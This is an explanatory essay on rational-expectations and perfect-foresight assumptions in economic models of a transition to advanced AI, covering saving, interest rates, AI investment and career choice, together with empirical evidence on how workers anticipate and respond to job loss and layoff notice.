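# Rational Expectations and Observed Behaviour When Technological Upheaval Is Anticipated

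## Rational expectations and perfect foresight explained

Rational expectations is the assumption that people's forecasts are right on average, given the information they have and how the economy works. Perfect foresight is the stricter assumption that people know the future path exactly. Economists use one or the other in most models where people's decisions today depend on what they expect to happen later, such as how much to save for old age or whether to build a factory.

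The assumption a model makes about expectations matters a great deal when a large change lies ahead. In many models of a transition to advanced AI, households and companies foresee the economy's course decades out, and they adjust their saving, investment and careers long before the change arrives. The transition path is the year-by-year course of output, wages, saving and employment between the old economy and the new one. Its early years depend heavily on what people expect to happen later. An economist could therefore have the technology exactly right and still get the first ten years wrong by assuming that people prepare when they do not.

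### Errors that average out, and no errors at all

Suppose a worker's pay next year is equally likely to be 100 or 60. A worker with rational expectations forecasts 80. That forecast will be off by 20 either way, but the errors cancel across many such workers, and nobody with the same information could do better. A worker with perfect foresight already knows whether the pay will be 100 or 60.

Leigh Tesfatsion, in *Introductory Notes on Rational Expectations*, gives the weak form of the assumption roughly as follows:

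forecast of v = E[v | I] + μ, where E[μ | I] = 0

Here v is the thing to forecast, I is the information the person has, and E[v | I] is the true average of v given that information. The error μ averages zero. The weak form sets no minimum on how much the person knows, so a badly informed farmer can satisfy it. In the strong form, which most economists use in their models, people also know everything the modeller knows, including the model's equations and everyone else's decision rules. Tesfatsion calls it "totally incredible" that people would know each other's rules in advance, though she says they might get close by learning. Perfect foresight is the strong form in a world without random shocks.

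Even the weak form requires that true probabilities exist for people's forecasts to match. Tesfatsion's counterexample is a firm trying to guess the price a rival will set while the rival is still working out its pricing strategy, so there is no correct probability yet for the firm to know. Forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology looks very similar when the companies that control it have not decided what to do with it.

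### Muth's farmers and Lucas's forecasters

The idea in its modern form comes from John Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*. He started with a crop that farmers must plant before they know what it will sell for. Measure everything as a distance from its normal level. Buyers take −βp when the price is p. Farmers bring γpᵉ + u to market, where pᵉ is the price they expected at planting and u is a disturbance such as the weather. Since the two quantities must match, the price comes out at

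p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β

Earlier economists often assumed that farmers expect last year's price to repeat. If β = 2, γ = 1 and last year's price was 10 above normal, farmers expect 10 above again, plant heavily, and drive the price to 5 below normal. The next year they expect 5 below, plant too little, and the price rises to 2.5 above. Each year they expect a price on the wrong side of normal, and they never notice. Muth objected that anyone who did notice could profit by speculating in the crop or selling the farmers a better forecast.

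His alternative was to set pᵉ equal to the average price the model generates, which is −E(u)/(β + γ). If nobody can predict the weather, E(u) is zero and farmers expect the normal price. Now suppose they learn before planting that a blight will cut the harvest by 6. They expect a price 2 above normal and plant 2 extra, and the price does rise by 2. If the blight had surprised them, the price would have risen by 3, because they would not have planted extra.

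Muth did not assume that business people solve equations, or that their predictions are perfect or all alike. Individual mistakes do little harm to his theory as long as they do not run in the same direction. He also knew that reported forecasts usually understate the changes that follow, and he showed that rational forecasters would produce the same pattern, since a good forecast leaves out whatever nobody could have foreseen. Such understatement is therefore weak evidence of irrationality.

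Muth also treated the hypothesis as testable. In a 1984 letter, he reported that the forecasts of five business firms, a very small sample, had failed the test of rational expectations. A colleague read the letter aloud at a panel discussion, which Hoover and Young (2013) transcribed in *Rational Expectations*. But Muth added that economists had "rather widely misinterpreted" his paper, which he had written largely in reaction to models that combined very naive forecasting with highly rational decisions.

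Macroeconomists took up the idea in the 1970s, above all through Robert Lucas. Forecasters at the time judged a proposed policy by fitting equations to people's past behaviour and then putting the new policy into them. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that these equations reflected expectations formed under the old policy. He gave the example of a consumer who spends a fixed share of lasting income. An equation in present and past income can describe this consumer's spending very well. If the government then announces a permanent supplement of 10 a year, the consumer sees at once that lasting income is up by 10 and spends accordingly. The equation at first treats most of the 10 as temporary, because past jumps in income often reversed. With plausible numbers (a discount factor of 0.95, and each year's income counting 0.7 times as much as the next year's), it predicts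 only a third of the true response in the first year. The gap closes in time if the supplement is constant, but Lucas showed that it never closes if the supplement grows.

Lucas's second example shows how the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment depends on how long companies expect it to last. If they think the credit is permanent, they want somewhat more equipment. If they think it will soon end, they hurry to buy while it lasts. With the interest and depreciation rates then in use, he calculated that a credit that comes and goes has about seven times the effect of one of the same size that companies believe to be permanent. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one, the effect was about four and a half times as large.

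### The case for assuming it

Lucas claimed that outsiders can predict how people will respond only when both sides share a view of what is coming. He did not suppose that people had "unnatural powers" to see through every policy. People's own best forecast is a natural place to start for an economist who needs to write down some expectations, and it has two further advantages.

One attraction of rational expectations is that it limits the modeller's freedom to choose beliefs. Before Muth, a modeller had to choose a forecasting rule with little to constrain the choice. Lucas and Sargent (1978), in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, complained that almost every existing model made expected inflation a weighted sum of past inflation, with weights adding up to one, and that no economic principle implied this. A modeller who can choose beliefs freely can get nearly any result, such as a boom by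 assuming enough optimism or a slump by assuming enough pessimism. Under rational expectations, beliefs follow from the rest of the model. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, wants to replace the assumption in models with many different households, but still counts it as an advantage that economists don't need to measure price expectations, because the theory implies them. An economist can therefore compute the whole path of an AI transition without asking households what they expect.

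The other advantage is that no policy can work by fooling people for ever. In the 1960s many economists thought a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Producers would mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods and produce more. People with rational expectations can make that mistake, because their information is limited, but they cannot keep making it once inflation is the settled policy. Lucas and Sargent treated the 1970s as the test. Leading models had predicted 4 percent unemployment alongside 4 percent inflation, but the decade brought the highest unemployment since the 1930s. Oil shocks make this evidence less clear, but few economists have since defended a permanent trade-off.

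Thomas Sargent, in his entry for the online encyclopedia Econlib, limits this to policies that work solely by creating false forecasts. A tax that changes people's take-home pay still changes their behaviour, however well they foresaw it. He expects good forecasts where people must forecast the same thing repeatedly, because they tend to get rid of avoidable errors. At the 2011 panel, the economist Dale Mortensen said that in a stable world, rational expectations just means that people learn about their surroundings and apply what they learn. He admitted that, as a theorist, he did not know what to do about unanticipated events.

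### Four steps from news to action

To prepare for a coming change, people have to hear about it, believe it, work out what it means for their own lives, and be able to act. An economist who finds that people did not prepare can ask which of these steps they missed.

Robert Shiller told the panel that a rational-expectations model of housing would assume that buyers forecast from a statistical record of house prices, but when he looked into it, he found no reliable record. He and Karl Case had to build one, and at first hardly anyone wanted it.

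The effect of the tax credit in Lucas's example depended on what companies believed, since a company can know the law in detail and still doubt that it will last.

Working out the consequences of a technological change is harder than learning that it is coming. A clerk may accept that software will transform office work without knowing whether it will raise their wage or eliminate their job. Moll quotes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who objected in 1935 that a person with perfect foresight "must master economic theory". Mortensen similarly said that the well-informed, sophisticated decision-maker of macroeconomics does not carry over to many choices that families face, such as pensions.

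Unlike the other steps, the ability to act does not involve forecasting. In a model, households can all have perfect expectations while some lack the money to act on them.

### A household whose income will fall

Suppose a household earns 100 a year for 5 years and then 60 a year for 15. Its savings earn no interest, and it cares as much about spending in year 20 as in year 1. Its total income is 500 + 900 = 1,400, or 70 a year. If it foresees the drop in income, it spends 70 every year, saving 30 a year for the first 5 years and then drawing down the resulting 150 by 10 a year. Economists call this consumption smoothing.

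A hand-to-mouth household spends its income as it arrives, whatever it expects to earn later. If its income falls from 100 a year to 60, its spending falls by 40 percent in a single year.

Among real households, that second pattern can come from one that never heard the news, one that heard it and did not believe it, or one that understood it perfectly and could not or did not save. Researchers cannot distinguish these households from spending figures alone. It helps to know what each household expected and when its spending changed.

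People can act early on an anticipated shock, which is a change that someone announces or forecasts before it takes effect. Nobody expects a surprise shock, which economists call an "MIT shock", but once it happens, people foresee the rest of the path. Groth (2016), in *Uncertainty, expectations, and asset price bubbles*, calls this treatment of surprise shocks "almost self-contradictory" because people who rule out surprises experience one and then rule them out again.

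Suppose the household spends 100 a year and learns of the pay cut only at the start of year 4. It has 200 + 900 = 1,100 of income left to come over 17 years, so it immediately cuts its spending by 35 percent, to about 65 a year. The news is a surprise, but the fall in income two years later is anticipated, so spending does not change when the pay cut arrives. Sargent's entry on Econlib credits Robert Hall with the general result that, under rational expectations and with nothing to stop people smoothing their spending, the best forecast of next year's spending is this year's, so only news should change it. Sargent judges that this theory of spending works "well but imperfectly".

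A liquidity constraint is a lack of savings or credit that stops a household from acting on what it expects. It limits spending most when the household expects its income to rise. If the example is reversed, so that income is 60 a year for 5 years and then 100 a year for 15, the household would like to spend 90 a year from the start, but it can do so only by borrowing 30 a year for the first 5 years. A household that expects its income to fall can smooth its spending by saving, though it may still need a loan to pay for retraining or a move.

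Present bias means giving extra weight to today over every later date. A household with this bias sincerely plans to start saving next January, but when January comes, the bias favours spending then too, and the household puts the plan off again. If it delays for three years, it ends up with the same 65 a year as the household that heard the news late, even though it knew all along.

### When doing little is reasonable

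A household can have sound expectations, and the means to act on them, and still do very little to prepare. Its needs today may matter more than steady spending later. A poor family that spends its spare cash repairing the car that gets its earner to work has not misjudged the future. Saving also gains a family nothing if it will qualify for public support once its income falls and that support shrinks by a dollar for every dollar saved.

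Insurance has a similar effect. If a partner's wage or an unemployment benefit replaces 30 of the 40 the household will lose, its income falls only to 90, its even level of spending is 92.5, and it needs to save 7.5 a year. An economist who overlooked the insurance and expected it to save 30 would conclude that the household had hardly reacted.

Now suppose the household is unsure whether the pay cut will come and correctly puts the odds at one half. It expects 80 a year in the later period, so it spends 85 and saves 15. Treating the average as if it were certain is exactly right only in a special case, described in QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, where the size of the risk does not affect the best decision. If the harm from each further cut in spending rose at an increasing rate, the household would save more than 15 as a precaution. In the special case, the household can spend 105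 a year if the pay cut does not come. If it comes, spending drops from 85 to 65, or by 24 percent. An observer who looked only at the households that lost income would see them save half of what they would have saved with perfect foresight and then cut back sharply, although no one could have made better forecasts.

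## What models of an AI transition assume people foresee

In models of an AI transition, what people foresee affects how much households save, how much investors put into AI and other capital, and which occupations workers choose. Savings pay for data centres, and career choices determine how many people are still doing a job when machines take it over. Economists make very different assumptions about what people know, from the exact date of full automation to only last month's hiring.

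### Saving and the interest rate

Much of the argument about saving concerns one price, the interest rate on safe loans after inflation. Suppose a household can lend a dollar for a year at a rate r. A dollar next year is worth less to it than a dollar today, partly because it is impatient and marks down anything a year away by a rate ρ. It also expects its spending to grow at a rate g, and an extra dollar matters less to a richer household. Let θ measure how much the household dislikes uneven consumption. If its spending rises by 1 percent, an extra dollar is worth θ percent less to it. The household is content with its present saving when

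1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ

For small numbers this is very close to

r = ρ + θg

With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. If θ is 2, the rates are 5 and 71 percent. The approximation ρ + θg would give only 61 percent for the second, because it is accurate only when growth is small. The rate rises because people who expect to be much richer want to save less or borrow against their future income. They cannot all borrow at once, so the rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend.

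Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this formula to transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. They took 30 percent annual growth as their benchmark for a good outcome. Foresight matters for long loans. If investors know that growth will be 2 percent a year for ten years and then 30 percent for twenty, it will average about 20 percent a year, and a thirty-year loan made today has to pay about 21 percent a year, even though growth won't pick up for another ten years.

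The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because lenders may never be repaid. A 5 percent annual chance of extinction works like extra impatience, raising ρ from 1 to 6 percent and the interest rate with 2 percent growth from 3 to about 8 percent. Share prices are a worse gauge of expectations, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, while extinction destroys the profits. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds meant either that transformative AI was far off or that investors were badly underestimating it.

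This argument does not require every household to look ahead. Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates would not move if nobody saw the change coming, but they point to models in which rates still rise when consumers are shortsighted and financial markets are not. They also describe cases where rates would not respond to a boom that everyone foresaw. This could happen if new products kept an extra dollar valuable however rich people became, or if people cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours'.

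### Saving to own the machines

The households in that argument expect to share in the growth. A worker might instead expect to lose their job to AI and the wage to go to the AI's owners. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this possibility. In the model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year on the day transformative AI arrives, and AI takes over all human work. Each household then receives a permanent share of the AI labour in proportion to its wealth on that day.

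Households in the model know all of this except the year of arrival. They all agree on how likely each year is, and Maresca based these probabilities on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra or by users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. The table gives the interest rates in the first year, long before AI has changed anything.

| Forecast of arrival | One-year rate, no race for AI labour | One-year rate, with the race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, with the race |
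|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Capital in this model earns its ordinary return and also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour. A bond gives no such claim, so people will lend only if the interest makes up for it. As everyone saves, capital accumulates and its ordinary return falls. Households start by saving about 80 percent of output, a figure Maresca calls "admittedly extreme". Because households are identical, they all save the same amount, so each spends less for years and ends up with the same share of AI labour it would have had anyway.

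Without the race, the same households would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich. So people with almost the same foresight might save 80 percent of output or spend down their wealth, depending on who they think will own the AI. Household saving is therefore a poor test of whether people see AI coming, since a family that saves little may be ignoring AI or counting on it.

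Maresca points out that the forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and that the average household probably holds very different beliefs. A natural next step would be a model that includes households with each set of beliefs.

Risk can reverse the effect on interest rates. Suppose average spending is about to rise by 10 percent, but half of all households will gain 50 percent and the other half will lose 30 percent, and no household knows which half it is in. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, a certain gain of 10 percent would put the interest rate at about 11 percent. With this risk, the rate would be about minus 4 percent. Households would accept a loss on safe savings because an extra dollar would be worth so much to them if their spending fell.

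In Maresca's later work, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The financial news company Blockworks quoted the explanation that people who live on wages and cannot invest in risky assets save more. If Maresca is right, bond yields can be low even when investors fully expect transformative AI.

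### How much saving can change

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a household that knows exactly when AI will be able to do each task. AI automates every task within 20 years in the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence, and within 5 in an aggressive one. The household applies the interest-rate formula in reverse, using the return on capital to decide how fast its spending should grow and therefore how much to save.

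In Korinek and Suh's model, automation takes tasks away from workers, while new capital makes their remaining tasks more valuable. Wages rise or fall depending on which happens faster. Korinek and Suh derive limits on output and wages that hold for almost any household saving preferences. The capital stock never grows at the lower limit, and at the upper limit it grows until its return just covers depreciation and households' impatience. Output and wages lie between these limits, which can be far apart.

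At full automation, the upper and lower limits on wages become equal. A worker then earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn, regardless of how much people have saved. Wrong expectations about AI could therefore change wages considerably before full automation, but not their final level.

The lower limit may be too high. It relies on households adding to their capital as its return rises, but in the version of Maresca's model without the race, households run theirs down for years because they foresee so much growth. An economy of such households could fall below the limit.

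Korinek and Suh also show that early wage growth could be misleading. In one example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Wage growth accelerates until AI has automated about 80 percent of tasks. At about 83 percent, wages start to collapse, eventually losing about 85 percent of their value. The household in the model would know about the collapse from the start. A worker with extrapolative beliefs, who projects recent trends forward, would be most confident about future wages just before the collapse.

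### A planner who knows how AI will develop

In *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, investment in AI determines how fast AI improves. A single planner runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, computer chips, research into better chips and software, and ordinary capital, choosing the split that gives a typical household the best lifetime consumption.

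In Epoch AI's model, the share of tasks AI can do depends on how much computing power goes into training it. The share doesn't rise until training reaches a certain scale. After that, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. In the baseline, the planner knows this whole curve from the start, and Epoch AI calls the planner "omniscient" about it.

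A planner who knows that full automation is coming wants it sooner, so they spend heavily at once. Epoch AI reported that, with its model's default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, or nearly 20 trillion dollars a year. Investment in computing power can exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its actual level at the time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best investment for 2025 at 25 trillion dollars, compared with the 500 billion dollars committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho explain that the figure is so large because workers around the world earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and AI would capture much of that. Bringing full automation forward by even a year or two could repay an enormous outlay.

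Potlogea and Ho could not say for certain why real investors spend so much less. AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits they create. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax the profits heavily, or may doubt that robots will cheaply replace physical work. Potlogea and Ho also mention possible failures of foresight, such as a bias towards expecting normal conditions to continue, a dislike of unknown odds, and copying what others do. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

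That last possibility makes it hard to read the gap as a measure of shortsightedness. GATE, for example, has no robots and lets software replace any worker. Potlogea and Ho thought it extremely unlikely that the world economy would grow by 23 percent in 2027, as it does in the default run. Epoch AI advises treating the results as a rough description of how investment and automation interact, not as precise predictions.

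### What happens when the planner is unsure

Epoch AI built an optional version of GATE in which the planner does not know how far automation can go. The user gives the planner a list of possible automation curves and sets the probability of each. All the curves follow the same path at first, but the wrong ones flatten out before full automation.

Suppose the planner considers three possible curves for the share of tasks AI can do. One stops at 30 percent, another stops at 60 percent, and the true one reaches 100 percent. The planner assigns them probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 percent, then chooses the investment with the best average outcome over all three, allowing for the fact that it will learn more later. While AI can do less than 30 percent of tasks, the curves are identical and the planner learns nothing about which is true. When a larger AI system passes 30 percent, the planner rules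 out the lowest curve and rescales the other probabilities to 33 and 67 percent. When AI passes 60 percent, only the true curve is left, so the planner knows it with certainty.

The planner's list of possible automation curves always includes the true one, so the planner never faces a path it had not considered. The true curve always ends in full automation, because Epoch AI wanted to study that case. Any planner who gives some weight to a plateau is therefore too pessimistic in every run. Users can simulate investors who are too cautious, but not investors who bet on full automation when AI stalls halfway.

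Another option makes the planner underestimate the returns to research. Epoch AI uses it to imitate companies that capture only part of the value of their discoveries. The planner bases its plan on these low estimates and never revises it, even as research yields more than expected. People with rational expectations would not make the same mistake every year.

Potlogea and Ho combined two options in their model. They set the perceived effect of research spending to a tenth of its real effect, and assumed a 50 percent chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Initial AI investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. The research option alone barely changed investment, so most of the fall came from uncertainty about how many tasks AI could ever do.

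A fall of 9 points is small for a planner who thinks AI has an even chance of stalling. But stalling at 30 percent is still a very good outcome in GATE, where growth can exceed 20 percent a year by that stage. The planner would invest heavily even if certain of the pessimistic curve. Investors who thought AI might add 1 or 2 percent to output over a decade would behave very differently, but Potlogea and Ho did not test that case.

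### Choosing an occupation

Users of Epoch AI's GATE model can assume either that displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or that they never work again. Epoch AI left out the cases in between, partly because modelling them would require assigning workers to tasks according to when the workers expected AI to automate each one.

That kind of expectation is central to the model in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017). Workers in the model do either routine jobs, which robots can take over, or non-routine jobs, which robots make more productive. Young people choose one kind before they start work and can never switch. They then work for 40 years and spend 20 in retirement. Training for non-routine work is harder for some than for others, so each person weighs how hard the training would be for them against the difference in lifetime wellbeing between the two careers.

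In the model, robots get cheaper at a steady rate that young workers know in advance, so someone who starts work in 1988 knows what routine and non-routine jobs will pay until 2027. In the paper's 2020 revision, 55 percent of those starting work between 1988 and 1997 choose non-routine jobs, as do 69 percent of those starting between 2018 and 2027. The share in the whole workforce is lower, rising from 46 to 62 percent over the same period, because older workers cannot change their earlier choice.

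Guerreiro and colleagues start their model in 1987 with an economy that has no robots. Automation comes as a surprise to incumbents, the people already working by then. Entrants, who are still choosing an occupation, have perfect foresight. No one in the model doubts an advance forecast of robots or trains for the wrong job because a forecast was wrong.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a government should tax robots while the incumbents in routine jobs are still working, because the tax props up the wages of people who cannot move to other work. Once those workers retire, the best tax is zero. Helping routine workers after that would mainly encourage more young people to take routine jobs, so the government does best to promise that future routine workers will get less help.

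Young people have to believe that promise, although every later government would be tempted to break it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government keeps its word. They also model a case in which the number of workers in each kind of job follows a fixed path, whatever the government does. In that case, the best robot tax is higher and fades gradually instead of ending after about three decades. If young people do not look ahead, or do not believe announcements about future policy, the case for ending the tax on schedule is much weaker.

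Foresight can also make automation more harmful. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) looks at careers in which people learn on the job as juniors and earn more later. Suppose such a career pays 50 in its early years and 100 in its later years. A young worker who counts later pay at half its value would value the career at 50 + 50 = 100. If AI takes over junior tasks, so that early pay falls to 20 and later pay rises to 130, total pay is still 150. But the young worker now values the career at 20 + 65 = 85, and some people will choose another one.

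The result is a shortage of experienced workers later on. Asriyan and colleagues show that if automating the junior tasks saves little money, the economy can produce less than before. The young workers in this model calculate correctly and look beyond starting pay. If they looked only at starting pay, they would see it fall from 50 to 20, and more of them would probably leave.

### Scenarios without foresight

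Korinek later helped to build a model in which people barely look ahead. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, follows the US economy month by month until 2030. The model separates cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, from all other occupations, which AI does not affect directly. Cognitive occupations employ about 62 percent of workers. The user sets the path of AI, and the model calculates the effects on output, wages and unemployment. The paper presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

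| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of a task done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 30 percent × 40 percent, or 12 percent, of all work. The cost savings on that work raise economy-wide productivity by about 3 percent. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent a year by 2030, but workers receive only 45 percent of all income, down from 60 percent, and unemployment in cognitive occupations is close to 20 percent. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34 percent higher. In an accompanying survey, US adults' median answers came close to the substantial scenario.

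The model assumes that the capital stock is 3 percent larger for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital, rather than modelling how people decide how much to save. In the substantial scenario, the rental price in 2030 is 4.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, so there is about 14 percent more capital, which accounts for more than half of the gain in GDP. The response of capital also affects wages, which are 1.9 percent higher but would be 5.5 percent higher if capital had fully adjusted. If capital responded too little, average wages could fall.

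Korinek and colleagues make capital respond more strongly to its return than five years of saving at historical rates would justify, because companies can raise money for computing power around the world and build data centres in a year or two. This is a reasonable guess about investors, but capital in the model still depends on its current return. Investors who foresaw the returns of 2030 would start building earlier.

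Workers look ahead even less. They are more likely to quit when people in their occupation found jobs easily the month before. Nobody retrains before losing a job, and cognitive workers must become unemployed before they can change occupation. New workers join each group in proportion to its size, so in the extreme scenario young people keep starting cognitive careers even as unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent. Employers plan for the number of workers they will need next month. Each year, cognitive wages close about half of the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed.

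Korinek and colleagues also leave out falls in demand. When people lose their jobs in the model, shops do not lose customers, so unemployment cannot cause more unemployment. Worried workers also do not spend less before the layoffs come, although a household that expected a large pay cut and wanted steady spending would. If many households did so, unemployment could rise before AI had replaced many people. Households that expected AI to make them rich would spend more, which could hide some of the early damage.

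## Workers who are told their jobs will end

A layoff letter gives a worker better information than almost any forecast of technological change, because it applies to one person, usually gives a date, and comes from the employer who makes the decision. Many workers suspect they will lose their jobs well before the letter arrives, and a few economists have measured how accurate those suspicions are.

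### What workers know beforehand

The Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50 and their spouses, asks workers for the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. In *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, Hendren (2017) found that the average answer was 15.7 percent, but only 3.1 percent of the workers lost their jobs involuntarily within the year.

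That gap does not prove workers are too gloomy. Someone whose true risk is 3 percent can overstate it by 50 points but cannot understate it by more than 3, so careless answers push the average up. Hendren therefore treats the answers as noisy clues to what people believe. Among workers with similar jobs, pay, age and years of service, each extra 10 points in the stated chance of job loss went with about 0.8 points more actual risk. A worker who answered 60 was about 4 points more likely to lose the job than one who answered 10, a large difference given an average risk of 3 percent.

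Families also acted on these suspicions. Spouses were about 2 percentage points more likely to have started paid work since the previous survey, two years earlier, when the worker put the risk above 50 percent than when the worker put it at zero. That is a large difference, since only 3.9 percent of spouses in the sample had started work in that period. The pattern was just as strong among workers who kept their jobs, so the spouses seem to have responded to the risk itself.

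Hendren also used another survey, which tracks household spending on food. Among people who still had jobs, those who would be unemployed a year later had already cut their food spending by 2.7 percent relative to everyone else. Their incomes had not yet fallen, so lower earnings do not explain the cut. Their food spending fell a further 7 to 8 percent when they became unemployed.

Most of these people knew little about the coming job loss when they cut their spending by 2.7 percent. Hendren estimates that workers learn about 80 percent of what they will know about a job loss in the last year before it, and only about 10 percent in the year before that. If a tenth of the news brings a cut of 2.7 percent, all of it would bring a cut of about 27 percent, provided that the response grows in proportion. The 27 percent is rough because the calculation takes beliefs from a survey whose respondents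 average 56 years old and spending from one whose respondents average 41. Even so, a small response does not show that workers ignored the news if they had received little of it.

### Too high on average, too slow to change

Hendren asked whether workers who feel at risk really are. A separate question is whether their worries rise when a recession makes layoffs more common. *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (Du, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of Canada working paper about American workers, compares the risk people reported, the risk a well-informed forecaster would have seen, and the rate at which people then lost or found jobs. The forecaster's estimates come from a statistical procedure that chose among some 600 economic series and survey answers, using only what was available in each month.

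When the forecaster's estimate of job-loss risk rose by 1 percent, the risk that workers reported rose by only 0.19 percent. Over the four recessions since 1990, the forecast risk of losing a job rose by about 50 percent from start to finish, while the risk workers reported rose by about 16 percent. Workers' beliefs about their chances of finding a new job followed the forecast more closely, moving about half as much as it did.

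Workers seem to overstate the risk of losing their job on average but react too little when it changes. Du and colleagues are cautious about the overstatement because the average depends on how one combines individual answers. The evidence that workers react too little is stronger, though the researchers had to reconstruct beliefs before 2013 from a different survey. Using only the years with direct answers, they found an even weaker response of 0.14.

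Some of this sluggishness could be sensible, because a survey average includes many people in safe jobs. A tenured teacher, for example, has little reason to worry more when construction companies start laying people off. Du and colleagues allowed for some of this by making a separate forecast for each level of education. Workers with no more than a high school education, who face the highest risk of losing their jobs, still responded least, at 0.17, compared with 0.33 for those with a degree. In the model that Du and colleagues built from these beliefs, households save too little as a recession begins. Total spending falls less at first than it would if they judged the risk correctly, but it takes longer to recover because they have smaller savings to draw on.

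### What formal notice changes

An employer often knows about a layoff months before the workers do and has a good reason not to tell them, because workers who know they are leaving spend time looking for other jobs and may put less effort into their current one. The employer bears this loss, while the workers benefit from starting their search early. Every country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has rules that require notice.

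The United States was late to require notice of layoffs. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires large employers to give two months' notice, still among the least generous rules in the OECD. New York and New Jersey require 90 days. In the early 1990s, economists such as Christopher Ruhm mostly judged the law by comparing workers at firms it covered with workers at firms it did not, after allowing for measurable differences between them. But large firms differ from small ones in many ways that affect how their former workers fare. Sara Malik of the University of Utah studied state notice laws instead. According to Malik's abstract on the American Economic Association's website, joblessness fell by 4 percentage points after states required notice. Women became 7 points more likely to find new work, while men's chances did not change.

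Sweden offers a cleaner comparison. Its law sets notice at one to six months, depending on how long the worker has been with the firm. Many agreements for private-sector office workers add another six months for people over 55 with at least ten years' service. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) uses records of layoffs from 2005 to 2016 to compare workers who were just over 55 when they received notice with workers who were just under. The two groups had similar backgrounds, so the age rule is the most likely reason for any sudden difference at 55.

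Being over 55 lengthened actual notice by about 2.6 months, from 6.7 months. The increase was less than six months partly because some workers did not qualify and partly because some employers paid workers to leave early. Average severance rose by about half a month's pay.

The workers with longer notice stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent almost exactly that much less time out of work, so they did not start their new jobs any later. They also took a smaller pay cut when they moved, about 6 percent for workers over 55 compared with about 9 percent for those under 55. Cederlöf and colleagues separated the effect of notice from that of severance using the fact that younger workers got more generous severance when many of the people laid off with them were over 55. Each extra month of notice raised pay in the next job by about 1.7 percent and cut time out of work by 0.6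 months. Severance kept people out of work longer and did not raise their later pay.

The pay advantage disappeared within two years, as workers with shorter notice moved on to better jobs. Notice was also costly to employers. Cederlöf and colleagues used the revenue of firms that had to keep notified workers for longer to estimate that a worker's productivity falls by about a third after notice is given. Some of their estimates were nearer a quarter and others nearer a half. They estimate that the gains from longer notice exceeded the losses by about 0.3 months' pay per worker, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true figure could be zero or less.

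The workers' job search suggests that many of them believed their letters. Normally about 10 percent of employed workers in the Swedish labour force survey were actively looking for another job. The share rose somewhat when the firm reported that layoffs were coming, and it jumped to around 30 percent when workers learned that they were on the list. Until then, workers who would get long notice searched about as much as those who would get short notice, so they probably did not know who would be on the list.

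Even after receiving the letter, most workers did not report actively searching for a job. Those with long notice, who had seven months on average, searched less during the first six months than those with short notice, who had less than two. They may have been procrastinating, or they may have been waiting for a good opening while they were still being paid. In the comparison at age 55, workers with longer notice found jobs just as quickly and at better pay, so any delay in searching did them no obvious harm.

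### The General Motors plant in Janesville

On June 3, 2008, General Motors announced that it would stop making vehicles at its plant in Janesville, Wisconsin, by 2010. In October it brought the date forward, and the plant made its last sport utility vehicle on December 23, 2008. Workers who had been planning for a closure up to two years away got less than seven months' notice. A small crew stayed until the following April to finish an order of trucks.

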